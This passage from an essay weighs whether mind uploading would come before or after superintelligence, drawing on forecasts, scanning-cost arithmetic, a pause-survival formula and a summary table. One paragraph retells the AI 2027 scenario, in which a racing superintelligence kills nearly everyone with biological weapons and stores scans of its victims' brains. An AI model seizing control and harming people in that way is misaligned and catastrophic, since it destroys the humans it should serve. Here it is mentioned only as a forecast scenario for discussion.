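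djbinder's schedule also assumes that someone wants an upload badly enough to put everything else second. Metaculus forecasters give only a 1 to 4.5 per cent chance that uploading will happen within five years of AGI. Both could be right, if uploading becomes possible soon after AGI but nobody makes it a priority. AI companies would have little reason to. At current prices, a language model can draft a 2,000-word memo for a few cents, while an upload that took three hours over it would use about $120,000 of computing.

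People who want to survive their own deaths might still push for uploading, and the order of events matters a great deal to them. Someone who is 60 in 2026 would be 107 in 2073, the Metaculus median for a human emulation. If superintelligence came in 2032 and uploads two years later, the same person would be 68. *Superintelligence 27* argues more generally that people who care mainly about those now alive have a reason to want advanced technology sooner, despite the risks.

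AI 2027 has a much darker version of this order. In the ending where the race between AI companies continues, superintelligence arrives in December 2027. In mid-2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, according to a passage that Vitalik Buterin quotes in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). Robots then scan the victims' brains and store the copies "for future study or revival". The scans come about two and a half years after superintelligence, which fits djbinder's schedule for the first scan but not for so many. With his fastest microscopes, scanning even one victim in a million would take about 130 million instrument-years, so the scenario assumes the kind of invention that he doubts. Uploading technology exists in this scenario, but civilisation doesn't migrate, since the copies are in storage and nobody chose to be there.

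### Uploads during a pause

In a mixed history, AGI comes first but uploads still arrive before superintelligence. Since AI can improve quickly, this probably requires governments to agree on a pause. If the pause has the same chance of collapsing every month and lasts $L$ months on average, the chance that it holds for the $M$ months that uploading takes is

$$P = e^{-M/L}$$

For a pause that lasts two years on average, the chance that uploading is ready before the pause ends is 61 per cent if it takes one year and 8 per cent if it takes five. djbinder's estimate of about a year assumes help from a superintelligence, which a pause would forbid, so 8 per cent is probably closer to the true chance.

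Spending money on uploading in advance would rarely determine whether uploads arrive before the pause ends. djbinder calculates that bringing uploads forward by nine days would raise the chance that they do by at most 0.9 percentage points, even if the pause had the most favourable length.

### When people could move

Migration by copying could begin once uploads are cheap enough to employ, which is much more likely if they don't have to compete with AI.

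Migration by choice needs a scan for each person. Suppose 16,000 microscopes could scan the first brain in a year, and their number doubled every year from the start, as fast as automated industry might grow. They would finish half of humanity after about 31 years. If the number doubled every month, they would finish in about three years. But the slower schedule would end with more than 5,000 microscopes for every person now alive, so somebody would have to invent a better scanner long before then. A superintelligence seems more likely to do that than a few hundred neuroscientists, so AI-first might bring migration by choice sooner, even though it removes the commercial reason for uploads.

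Running the uploads would also have to take less computing power. One way might be to train an artificial neural network to copy what an emulation does. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's central estimate for matching the brain's abilities is $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, far less than a detailed brain model needs. djbinder thinks this training could probably reproduce what a person does over the next few seconds, but is much less confident that it could reproduce how their beliefs and memories change over years. The network would also be a simulation rather than an emulation, so people who moved into virtual space this way would have even more reason to ask whether they had moved at all.

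| Order | Date of superintelligence | Date of uploading | Date of migration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploads first, soon | Hardly changes, because the first uploads are few and slow | Decades earlier than most forecasts | By copying, once running costs fall far enough; by choice, after a better scanner |
| Uploads first, late | Possibly within months or a few years of the first fast uploads | Set by neuroscience and funding | By copying, within a few years if the economy doubles monthly |
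| AI first, no pause | Set by AI research; a small emulation programme brings it forward by about a day | Possible about a year after superintelligence, if someone makes it a priority | Little or none by copying; by choice, perhaps within decades, if people are still in a position to choose |
| AGI first, then a pause | Later, by as long as the pause lasts | Probably several years after AGI | Unlikely to get far before the pause ends |
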